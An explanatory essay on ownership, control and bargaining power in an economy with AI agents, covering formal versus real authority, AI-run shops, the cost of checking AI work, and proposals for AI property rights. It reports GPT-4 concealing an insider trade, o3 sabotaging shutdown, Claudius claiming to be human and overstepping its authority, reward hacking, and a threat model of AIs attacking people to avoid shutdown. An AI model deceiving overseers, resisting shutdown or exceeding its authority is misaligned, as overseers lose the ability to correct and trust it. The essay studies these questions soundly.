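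Certified delegation does better than both alternatives in their simulations, but they describe these as illustrations of how the model behaves under chosen values, not estimates of any real dispute. The result also depends on a standard that separates safe agents from unsafe ones at a reasonable cost. Whoever writes that standard gains some of the control the platform loses, and an expensive test could exclude small providers whose agents are safe.

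A developer may want different access rules depending on its role. OpenAI benefits when other companies' websites admit its agents. But ChatGPT is also a platform for other companies' apps, and OpenAI's *Plugin terms* allow it to remove any app at any time and for any reason.

### Open weights as an outside option

A business can avoid much of the developer's control by using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It can run its copy on its own or rented computers, and the developer can't alter the copy or switch it off remotely. If a cloud provider raises its price, the business can move the same model to another provider. The business still has to follow the licence and arrange its own updates and security.

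Even a business that never downloads an open-weight model can benefit from having the option. Suppose the best open-weight model is six months behind the best closed one. A café chain whose ordering system already worked well six months ago would lose little by using the open model, so a closed developer can charge it little more than the cost of running that model plus the cost of switching. The open model is a poorer substitute for a company that needs the newest abilities, for instance to find security flaws before attackers do.

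Open weights also raise a security question, particularly when a foreign company trained the model. A business can switch off a downloaded model's connection to its developer, but the weights may still contain flaws or hidden behaviour. A government may therefore have good reason to keep such models out of sensitive work.

A ban on foreign models would weaken government contractors' bargaining power, though. Suppose the best foreign open-weight model is six months behind the closed models and the best domestic one is a year behind. A contractor that could no longer use the foreign model would have a worse alternative to the closed ones, so closed developers could charge it more.

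Open weights prevent the developer from exploiting a business's switching costs through the copy the business already has, though those costs remain. The business still depends on somebody releasing the next version, and the companies that now give weights away could stop.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

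Customers could still use the existing models during the delay, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment. Anthropic's commercial terms do not promise a new model or a date for one, so a business that had planned around a better Claude in the spring has no claim under them. The decision to delay was Anthropic's because it controls the weights, computing budget and release.

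This was residual control but not hold-up, since Anthropic asked its customers for nothing in return. It may even have weakened its bargaining position. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. If competitors keep up their pace, Anthropic's customers will have better alternatives than before. Investors did not seem worried. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the share price jumped on the news, less than two weeks after Anthropic's initial public offering, though a single day's trading is weak evidence of what owners want.

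The delay also suggests a reason not to give customers a veto over such decisions. A café chain would lose something by waiting for a better model but would suffer very little of the harm if someone stole and misused the weights, so it would probably have voted against the delay. The developer wouldn't suffer all of that harm either, and it loses business if it waits while others continue, so its choice may depend on who holds the votes inside the company.

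*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei himself called for compulsory testing by the government or licensed organisations, and for rules that block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety also improves. Under such rules, Anthropic could still delay a model for longer than the law required, but it could no longer decide alone to go ahead with one.

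## Formal ownership and actual decision-making when the AI knows more

A company can hold every legal right over an AI system and still decide very little itself. Suppose the café chain's AI purchasing agent proposes a new coffee importer. An executive has the right to refuse, but comparing the offers would take her a day and the agent's earlier proposals mostly worked out, so she approves this one within a minute.

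In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the human organizations they describe, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. At each step the person in charge could refuse, but she seldom does if the person below her knows far more and wants roughly the same things, because her own uninformed choice would probably be worse.

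### How closely an owner checks

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner and her agent face several projects that look alike at first. Some would turn out so badly that neither would pick one at random. The owner has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. If she learns, she chooses her favourite, which is worth 1 to her. If only the agent learns, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. His favourite is also hers with probability c (α in the paper), and otherwise it is worth nothing to her. If neither learns, they do nothing.

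Suppose that finding out with probability E costs her E²/2. Her expected gain is then

E + (1 − E)ec − E²/2.

If she never looks, the agent's proposals still bring her ec on average, so looking adds only 1 − ec, and she sets E = 1 − ec. The agent effectively decides when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose the agent is an AI system with c = 0.8. At e = 0.5, the owner sets E at 0.6 and the AI decides 20% of cases. If a better model raises e to 1, she cuts E to 0.2 and the AI decides 80%, although her legal rights have not changed. She still overrules the AI about as often, in 4% of all cases instead of 6%, so the number of vetoes is a poor measure of who is in control.

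Supervising many systems has a similar effect. If the cost depends on her total effort, an owner with ten such systems at e = 1 sets E at 0.02 for each, and the systems decide 98% of cases. Aghion and Tirole also find that owners check less when a decision is urgent, and may check less when several share the profit. At e = 0.5, two equal partners who investigate separately have a 41% chance that at least one finds out, compared with 60% for a single owner, because each leaves some of the work to the other.

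This neglect has an advantage with a human agent, who chooses e himself and works harder to find good projects if the owner is unlikely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole show that an owner should take on more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because being overloaded makes her promise to leave them alone believable. This reason for neglect is much weaker with an AI system, whose e depends mainly on its training, tools and computing power.

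### What it costs to misjudge the AI

The owner can be better off when the AI decides more. In the example, her gain net of effort rises from 0.58 to 0.82, because the AI finds good projects and saves her work. Without the AI, she would have investigated everything herself and gained 0.5. In this model, a better-informed AI always leaves her better off if she judges c correctly. This holds even when c is low, because she then checks more.

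In Aghion and Tirole's model, the owner knows c. The table extends the model to an owner who believes c is 0.8 when it is actually 0.3.

| True c | Owner's estimate of c | e | Owner's effort (E) | Cases the AI decides | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 7.5% | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.55 |
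| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.42 |

An owner who overestimates c this badly would have done better without the AI, and a more capable AI makes her result worse. Her loss from the mistake is half the square of e times her error in c, so it quadruples when e doubles.

She could notice the mistake from the cases she checks. At e = 1, she expects to disagree with the AI in two out of ten of them but would actually disagree in seven. This works only if the checked cases resemble the rest and she can recognise a bad proposal.

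How closely the owner should check proposals also depends on how much harm a bad one could do. In the example, a proposal that doesn't suit her brings her nothing. If it instead caused her a loss of 1, approving without looking would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 at e = 1, and she would set E at 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the loss were 4 or more, she would gain nothing by approving blindly. The same c may justify letting an AI order next week's coffee but not letting it commit the chain to a twenty-year lease.

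### Why an AI's instructions leave gaps

The value of c depends partly on how well people can tell an AI system what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) introduced the comparison between an AI system's objective and an incomplete contract. Developers train some systems with a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. Ideally, it would give the right score in every situation, as a complete contract would set the right payment for every circumstance. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score by circling a few targets and never finished the race.

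Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers cannot foresee everything, and every extra detail takes work. They do not yet know how to express some goals in a form that a machine can learn from, much as the parties to a contract cannot prove some kinds of effort to a court. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

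Rewarding everything that is easy to measure can be a mistake. Paying teachers by their pupils' test results may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to test. An AI rewarded only for speed or sales could likewise neglect goals that are harder to measure.

Ownership makes a person care about the whole result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving an AI system a broader objective as an equivalent. Without legally owning anything, a system that labels photographs on a social network could also earn rewards for the network's growth and lose them for bad publicity.

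Most contracts between people work despite their gaps because law, social norms and conscience cover what the contracts leave out. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that others would blame her, and that she would feel bad about breaking it. If she and her employer disagree about what she owed, a court can decide. A robot rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breakage would knock the vase over.

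A rule such as "disturb as little as possible" would not solve the problem. The boxes might contain equipment that injured people need urgently, or the vase might be sacred to the people waiting for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict whether a community would judge an action wrong in its context, and to count that against the action.

Current AI models come closer to this than the robot does. They are trained on vast amounts of human writing and can usually predict what people would think of a broken vase. But they mostly don't face the pressure that makes the worker careful, because they have no wages or reputation of their own to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that outside penalties would transfer easily to machines. For example, making the café chain liable for its purchasing agent's mistakes has no direct effect on the agent.

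An AI system can also know a norm and still break it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) summarizes a 2023 simulation in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, made an illegal trade on inside information and hid the reason for it from its supervisor. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but its concealment suggests that it knew the rule.

### Shops run by AI systems

Several experiments have put AI systems in charge of small businesses with very short instructions, so the systems had to decide for themselves nearly everything the instructions left out. The start-up Andon Labs took part in all the experiments described here.

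In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the instructions, which began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and told Claudius to make a profit. Claudius owned nothing, but it chose the stock and talked to customers. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes far below cost, and for a while it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", though it thought most of the failures could be fixed.

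Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Claudius still could not pay for anything without a human, and people had to stop it from making bad decisions. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, it offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, although this was below California's minimum wage and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Its instructions didn't cover these situations, but it backed down as soon as people told it what the law was.

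When Wall Street Journal journalists acted as customers, they got the AI to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs then gave AI systems whole premises to run. In San Francisco, the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a shop with a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the goods, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the chief executive. By August, the shop had made sales but no profit. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported in September that it was still losing money, though its employees were satisfied.

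The first dismissal at Luna's shop shows that people still had a part in important decisions, although Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers" in these businesses (Fortune, 2026). An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded only with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

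Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. It therefore has formal authority over the staff, while Luna has real authority over most routine choices. In a similar arrangement that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent acts without asking first, and the owner intervenes afterwards only if the mistake is serious enough to justify intervening.

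The café in Stockholm had even vaguer instructions. Its agent, Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet access, advertised jobs, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. But it ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required, as well as 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text the model can consider at once, which made it lose track of earlier orders.

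Within about a month of opening in mid-April, the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup, and had sold about $5,700 worth of goods. It has not recovered since. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

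Luna and Mona lost track of their own policies and orders, so they were poorly informed, which corresponds to a low e in the model. Claudius's discounts look more like a difference in aims, or a low c. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made Claudius act like "a friend who just wants to be nice", even when that cost the business money. Better memory and stronger models should raise e but won't necessarily raise c.

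The losses are weak evidence about what AI can do in business generally. Many new shops lose money, and without a comparable shop under a human manager it is hard to tell how much of the loss was the AI's fault. In August, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and developers have released much stronger models since. The experiments are more informative about supervision. People could easily recognise an unwanted crate of gloves or an employee who was always late, but they would find it harder to judge a complicated investment or a medical research plan.

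### The cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will become the main limit on what AI can usefully do. For each task, they compare the cost of having an AI do the work with the cost of having a person check the result. The first cost falls as computing power grows and knowledge accumulates. They calculate the second by multiplying the expert's wage by the time it takes for a mistake to show up, then dividing by her experience. A programming error may show up within milliseconds, but a bad investment in a start-up may take years.

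Experience makes checking faster but not always cheaper. If one expert takes half as long as another to check the same work but earns two and a half times as much per hour, using her costs 25% more.

Suppose AI could do 80 out of 100 tasks more cheaply than people, but checking its work was affordable for only 50 of those 80. Catalini and colleagues expect this gap, here 30 tasks, to widen. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over beginners' tasks, there will be fewer experts later. Employment of young Americans has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, which fits this prediction, though it is unclear how much of the drop AI caused. Experts who correct an AI also produce training data for its successor, which may reduce the need for those experts.

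If Catalini and colleagues are right, much of the income from AI will go to those who can check its work and pay for the mistakes that remain. They expect companies to sell insured results instead of software, and think a few firms with enough capital to cover large losses could dominate that business. Bargaining power would then depend on being a trusted and solvent guarantor as well as on owning a model or machine.

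This prediction depends on the assumption that AI cannot take over the checking as well. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI can check cheaply, but object that an AI checker may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose an AI gets 10% of decisions wrong. A checker that misses a tenth of these errors leaves 1% of all decisions wrong. If the checker instead misses half of the errors because it tends to make the same mistakes, 5% of decisions stay wrong, although the owner may still believe the figure is 1%.

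In Project Vend, a small test, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It also raised no objection to the onion contract. Anthropic explains that both ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses. It thinks the business may have become profitable despite the manager.

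It helped more to require Claudius to look up what suppliers offered before quoting a price or a delivery time. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. No person had to take part in each check. The procedure worked because it compared the AI's answer with outside facts, whereas the manager mostly added a second opinion from the same source. This was one experiment with models from 2025, but it suggests that AI can do more of the checking where independent evidence is available.

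Mathematics is an extreme case because a computer program can check every step of a formal proof, even if no human follows the argument. Catalini and colleagues class mathematical proofs and protein folding as easy to check. A person may still need to confirm that the proven statement is the one she meant, but that is usually far less work than checking the proof.

At the other extreme, nobody can quickly find out whether a ten-year business strategy is good. A human expert may judge it better than an AI, but neither can observe the result in advance. Checking is limited more by a lack of evidence than by a lack of human attention, and replacing the AI checker with a person would not provide that evidence. Catalini and colleagues' argument seems strongest for work between these extremes, where an experienced person can recognise a mistake that no simple test would catch. That range of work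 may shrink as AI checkers improve, especially if they come from different developers and don't share the same weaknesses.

Even when a company can check an AI's work, it may check too little if some of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people. When Mona placed mistaken orders, it often sent suppliers several emails marked "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change them, and the police had to return a diagram for revision. Willison (2026) objects that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part, and wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner who bears only half of what is at stake makes half the effort. At e = 1 and c = 0.8, she would set E at 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the AI would decide 90% of cases. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend strict liability, compulsory insurance and records that auditors can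 inspect. Without such rules, they expect companies that skip the checks to undercut those that pay for them, because buyers cannot easily tell which companies check.

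## Proposals to let AI systems own property and make contracts

Claudius ran its shop without owning any of it. Under the property-rights theory, this arrangement could be wasteful, because an asset should belong to whoever makes the most important non-contractible investment in it or is indispensable to it. If AI systems came to meet both conditions, they would seem to be the right owners of most productive assets.

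### When ownership would motivate an AI

Suppose an AI can run the machine from the earlier examples by itself. A developer trains the AI to skill x at a cost of x²/2, and the AI then produces goods worth 10x. If the developer owns both the AI and the machine, it trains the AI to the ideal skill level of 10, for a net value of 50. If the AI owned itself and the machine, it would keep the whole 10x, and the developer would have no reason to train it.

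The answer changes if the AI has goals of its own and nobody can make it work hard through training or monitoring. Suppose it again needs the partner, and its effort x uses computing time it would rather spend on those goals, which costs it x²/2. If it is someone's property, it keeps nothing, so it makes no effort. If it could make contracts and keep its pay while the partner owned the machine, it would receive 5x, like the human worker, and choose x = 5. If it also owned the machine, it would receive 8x and choose x = 8. Net value rises from 0 to 37.5 and then to 48, so most of the gain comes from the rights to make contracts and keep pay, which every human employee has, rather than from owning the machine.

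Ownership can motivate an AI system only if it has lasting aims, a use for what it earns and some effort it can withhold. Copying further weakens the case for letting AI systems own property. A mine may depend on one manager with a rare skill, but whoever controls an AI's weights can run another copy, so the indispensable party may be the holder of the weights.

It is unclear whether current systems have lasting aims. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more when told that no other copy of them existed. These systems act as if their own continuation matters, but how strongly they do so depends on a few words in the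 prompt. Guive Assadi argues for AI property rights in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, but would not extend them to a model like Claude 4.5 Opus. He would wait for systems whose goals stay fairly consistent across contexts.

### A game between people and AI systems

The best-developed proposal rests on safety, not on effort. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. Their argument has five steps:

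1. Developers cannot reliably give AI systems the goals they want, so some highly capable systems will have partly different goals.
2. The law treats these systems as property, so their owners may delete or retrain them. An owner will want to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%.
3. A system that can plan will foresee this. It cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist. Since governments would help the owner, it has a reason to disable people in general.
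4. Neither side can make a believable promise to leave the other alone.
5. Many small trades under enforceable contracts can make peace worth more to both sides than victory.

The payoffs below illustrate the situation when AIs have no rights. An "attack" by people includes shutting down or retraining an AI. An "attack" by AIs means permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
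|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gains by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects people to shut it down.

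A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it is too fragile. Suppose that under this right people still put the AI to work but treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight a war that is worth 1,000 to it. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would be possible. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people less than 2,999. They would do better by leaving it alone, and an AI that people leave alone does best by attacking. People also give something up every day that they honor the right, so the AI may expect them to withdraw it.

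Trade makes both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court could enforce this contract, but not a treaty against all-out conflict, because the winner might leave no court to enforce it. The AI would need property rights to keep its payment, and the right to sue so that nobody could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, slightly more than it would gain from a successful attack, which would end the trading.

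Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving later gains less weight) and say that including it would generally just require more trades, which is true only up to a point. If each trade counts for 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to 5,000 at most. With one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year, and a patient trader could easily stay below it. With one trade a year, the discount would have to stay below 0.06% a year, which hardly anyone would manage. Trade must also have no known end, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would gain by attacking just before it, and so would want to attack before the other did.

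Even with endless trade, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking first. Trading is better only if the chance of an attack is below about 0.1% when peace is worth 5,001, or below 83% when it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AI systems rights early, before the systems are dangerous. People would then be giving up something they could have taken by force, which would show that they mean to trade.

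Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious violence in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But a 1999 review found only about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. All of this evidence also concerns groups with similar abilities.

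The argument applies only to AI systems of intermediate power. People can control a weak AI, and an AI that could defeat them with almost no loss to itself would gain little from trade. The argument also depends on the claim that conflict is nearly certain if these systems lack rights. If better training can bring an AI's goals close enough to its owner's, the dilemma does not arise.

### Would AI systems without rights work badly?

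Salib and Goldstein also make an economic case. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which sets it out, compares company-owned AI systems with serfs and slaves. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, because someone else takes the result. They cannot move to the jobs where their work is worth most, and their promises are hard to enforce legally. According to one study, abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39% to 86%. In the Soviet Union, the roughly 3% of sown land that stayed in private hands produced about half of the country's food.

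This history shows what happens when workers can hold back effort, and it is unclear whether AI systems can. Serfs had interests of their own before any lord gave them orders, whereas a developer can change what an AI system pursues. The misallocation argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on workers holding back effort. OpenAI is unlikely to let its best model work for Anthropic, even if the model would be more useful there. But licensing could capture part of the gain from such a move without giving the model any rights.

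Developers might stop building systems that they could not own. Windfall Trust suggests giving developers a share of the systems' earnings, but that restores only part of the incentive. In the example of an AI that runs the machine alone, a developer with a half share would train it to 5 instead of 10, and the net value would be 37.5 instead of 50.

Rights would also give AI systems part of what the economy produces. Windfall Trust considers a case in which they consume half of output and argues that faster growth would eventually make up for it. If rights raised growth from 5% to 7% a year, output after about 37 years would be twice what it would have been without them. Until then, people would have less than if AI systems had no such rights, and people would never catch up if the AI systems' share kept rising as fast as output.

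### Assadi's case for people who no longer work

In Salib and Goldstein's game, people are safe as long as AI systems gain from trading with them. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, drops this condition. He imagines that people do no useful work and no longer own AI systems, but live on income from land, shares and other property. He argues that AI systems would still respect this property because they would rely on the same rules to protect their own.

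Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where all property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution and divide that property among themselves. They don't, partly because everyone else would wonder who was next and would have less reason to work and invest. Assadi also points to Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations cannot account for the whole collapse.

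Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, objected that AI systems could distinguish owners who do something useful from owners who do not, and take property from idle people without alarming any AI that still worked. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will also be obsolete one day. If older systems have savings and expect newer ones to overtake them, they have a reason to oppose a rule that allows taking property from those who are no longer useful.

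That reply holds only if AI progress continues and older systems remain separate owners. Filan suggested that developers might be able to upgrade older systems instead, since an AI's workings are easier to inspect and change than a brain's. Assadi answered that people might then be upgraded as well. He may be right, but if AI is easier to upgrade, there could be a long period in which only people are obsolete.

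The historical evidence is mixed on whether seizing one group's property makes everyone else fear for theirs. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The damage spread as Assadi would expect, but it didn't stop the seizures. Slave societies are a harder case for him, because they show that a property system can be stable without including everyone. Slaveholders protected one another's property for generations while denying any to the people they enslaved, and Windfall Trust itself notes that such systems could be very profitable for those in charge.

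Assadi adds that if AI systems could demand wages, developers would have a stronger commercial reason to align them, presumably because a system that shares its user's goals would work for less.

### Companies run by AI and owned by people

Arbel and colleagues propose a more modest change, which would let AI systems use property while people remain its legal owners. They start from the problem of deciding who is liable for what AI systems do. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to speed up her internet connection. It creates seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later the FBI tells her that her network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to do this.

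One proposal is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, a company managed by AI systems. Like any company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key. The manager could then issue limited permissions to other systems, such as allowing one copy to inspect network settings and another to spend up to $100. A bank could check each permission against a public register in a fraction of a second. Anything a system did with the company's credentials would legally be the company's act.

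The owners would have to be identifiable people, and the company would have to disclose their identities. As in an ordinary company, they could normally lose only what they had invested. If an A-corp with $50,000 caused $1 million of damage, the victims could recover only $50,000 unless a court held the owners personally liable, for example because they had given the company too little money for the risks it took.

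A fine could also influence the AI systems themselves. They need money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager that could lose the company's assets has a reason to obey the law. Arbel and colleagues expect badly managed A-corps to run out of money, leaving those whose managers pursue consistent goals. They also expect each company's goals to generally match those of its top AI managers. That would make fines effective, but shareholders who want dividends should worry that the manager might prefer to spend the profit on something else.

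In property-rights theory, the shareholders hold the income rights, but they hold residual control only if they can cancel the key and appoint another manager. If they can, they keep that control even when the AI has real authority over most decisions. Otherwise, the AI decides whatever the contracts leave open, which makes it the owner in the theory's sense, whoever is registered as the owner.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, because he thinks they would mostly serve criminals. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would make AI systems easier to trace. A-corps would do this only if unregistered systems could not do business, so they want the law eventually to require registration and to make businesses check credentials. Relying on customers to avoid unregistered systems would not be enough, because those systems can also harm people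 who never chose to deal with them, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving vehicle.

### Wages, wealth and the stronger party

An A-corp's profits belong to people, but under Salib and Goldstein's or Assadi's proposal AI systems could save for themselves. They might soon own nearly everything. Suppose they start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest enough for it to grow by 15% a year, while people's wealth grows by 5%. They would own half of all wealth after about 50 years and 99% after about a century. People would then be nearly 140 times as rich as at the start, so their small share need not mean poverty, but they would have residual control over only 1% of all wealth. Windfall Trust proposes to address inequality by taxing large fortunes and redistributing the money, which would work only if the AI systems that owned the other 99% could not prevent it.

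Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people earning for longer than many assume. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves $200 by paying an accountant $300 to do it and billing for that time instead. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers if computing power is scarce, the same condition that could protect the worker's job in the machine example.

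Comparative advantage guarantees that a trade exists, but the trade may not pay enough to live on. If directing a repair robot for an hour uses computing power worth $50 elsewhere, the AI will pay a person up to $50 for an hour of the same work. If chips become plentiful and that computing power is worth $2, the AI will pay at most $2, whatever food costs. Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails if AI systems run short of something people need to survive, such as energy. They hope that powerful AI would remove such shortages, perhaps by developing fusion power.

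Rights might also help AI systems displace people, since money buys computing power, weapons and influence. Salib and Goldstein admit that a system that people could at first have defeated in a war might use its earnings to become unbeatable. They reply that the system would have attacked anyway without rights, so at worst rights delay the conflict. This reply depends on their claim that conflict is nearly certain without rights. If people could have kept the system under control, granting it rights would have created the danger.

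Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights. AI systems could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to disclose how they used computing power. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving them rights to privacy or unlimited copying, and take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. An AI system that owns property could lose it for breaking these rules, but only if somebody is strong enough to take it away.

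The stronger side could also rewrite the rights. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would end a profitable trade. But the terms may still change without an open breach. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40% from fighting. If the AI systems' chance of winning rose to 90%, they would expect 72% and people 8%. A peaceful settlement could leave people with anything from 8% to 28%. Peace would still be better than war for both sides, but people would have lost much of their property through bargaining.

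### The law today

No AI system can currently own property or make a contract for itself. Salib and Goldstein describe agreements between people and AI systems as unenforceable at best, and a system's owner may take whatever it earns.

Under company law, an owner of property need not be human, but people are usually in charge. Delaware, for instance, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. But Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations whose members govern them through software, which Arbel and colleagues regard as a precedent for A-corps. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software could already control a legal entity through private agreements. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested, in a non-binding resolution, a status of "electronic persons" who would be liable for the harm they cause.

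## Whether owning capital would keep people in control

Under current law, people will own every machine, model and company, no matter how much of the work AI does. A common hope is therefore that people who lose their wages could live on dividends, rent and interest, as landed families once lived on their tenants' rents. In the terms of property-rights theory, they would hold both the income rights and the residual control rights. This arrangement could fail because most people own too little to live on, or because owners' rights might no longer let them decide anything.

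### How workers have gained from other people's capital

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, so inequality grows from one generation to the next unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future with advanced AI.

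Until now, capital has needed workers. A carpenter's third hammer adds little because she has only two hands. When the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns its owner less, and the carpenter earns more because hands are now scarce relative to hammers. So saving by the rich has raised other people's wages and lowered the return on wealth.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with equipment. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. As capital accumulates, owners' share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

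Suppose an economy produces 100 × (0.4Kʳ + 0.6)^(1/r), where K is the amount of capital relative to today and r = 1 − 1/elasticity. The number of workers stays fixed. The table shows what happens if capital quadruples (figures rounded).

| | Output | Owners' income | Wages | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Four times the capital, elasticity 0.5 | 143 | 20 | 122 | 14% |
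| Four times the capital, elasticity 2 | 196 | 112 | 84 | 57% |

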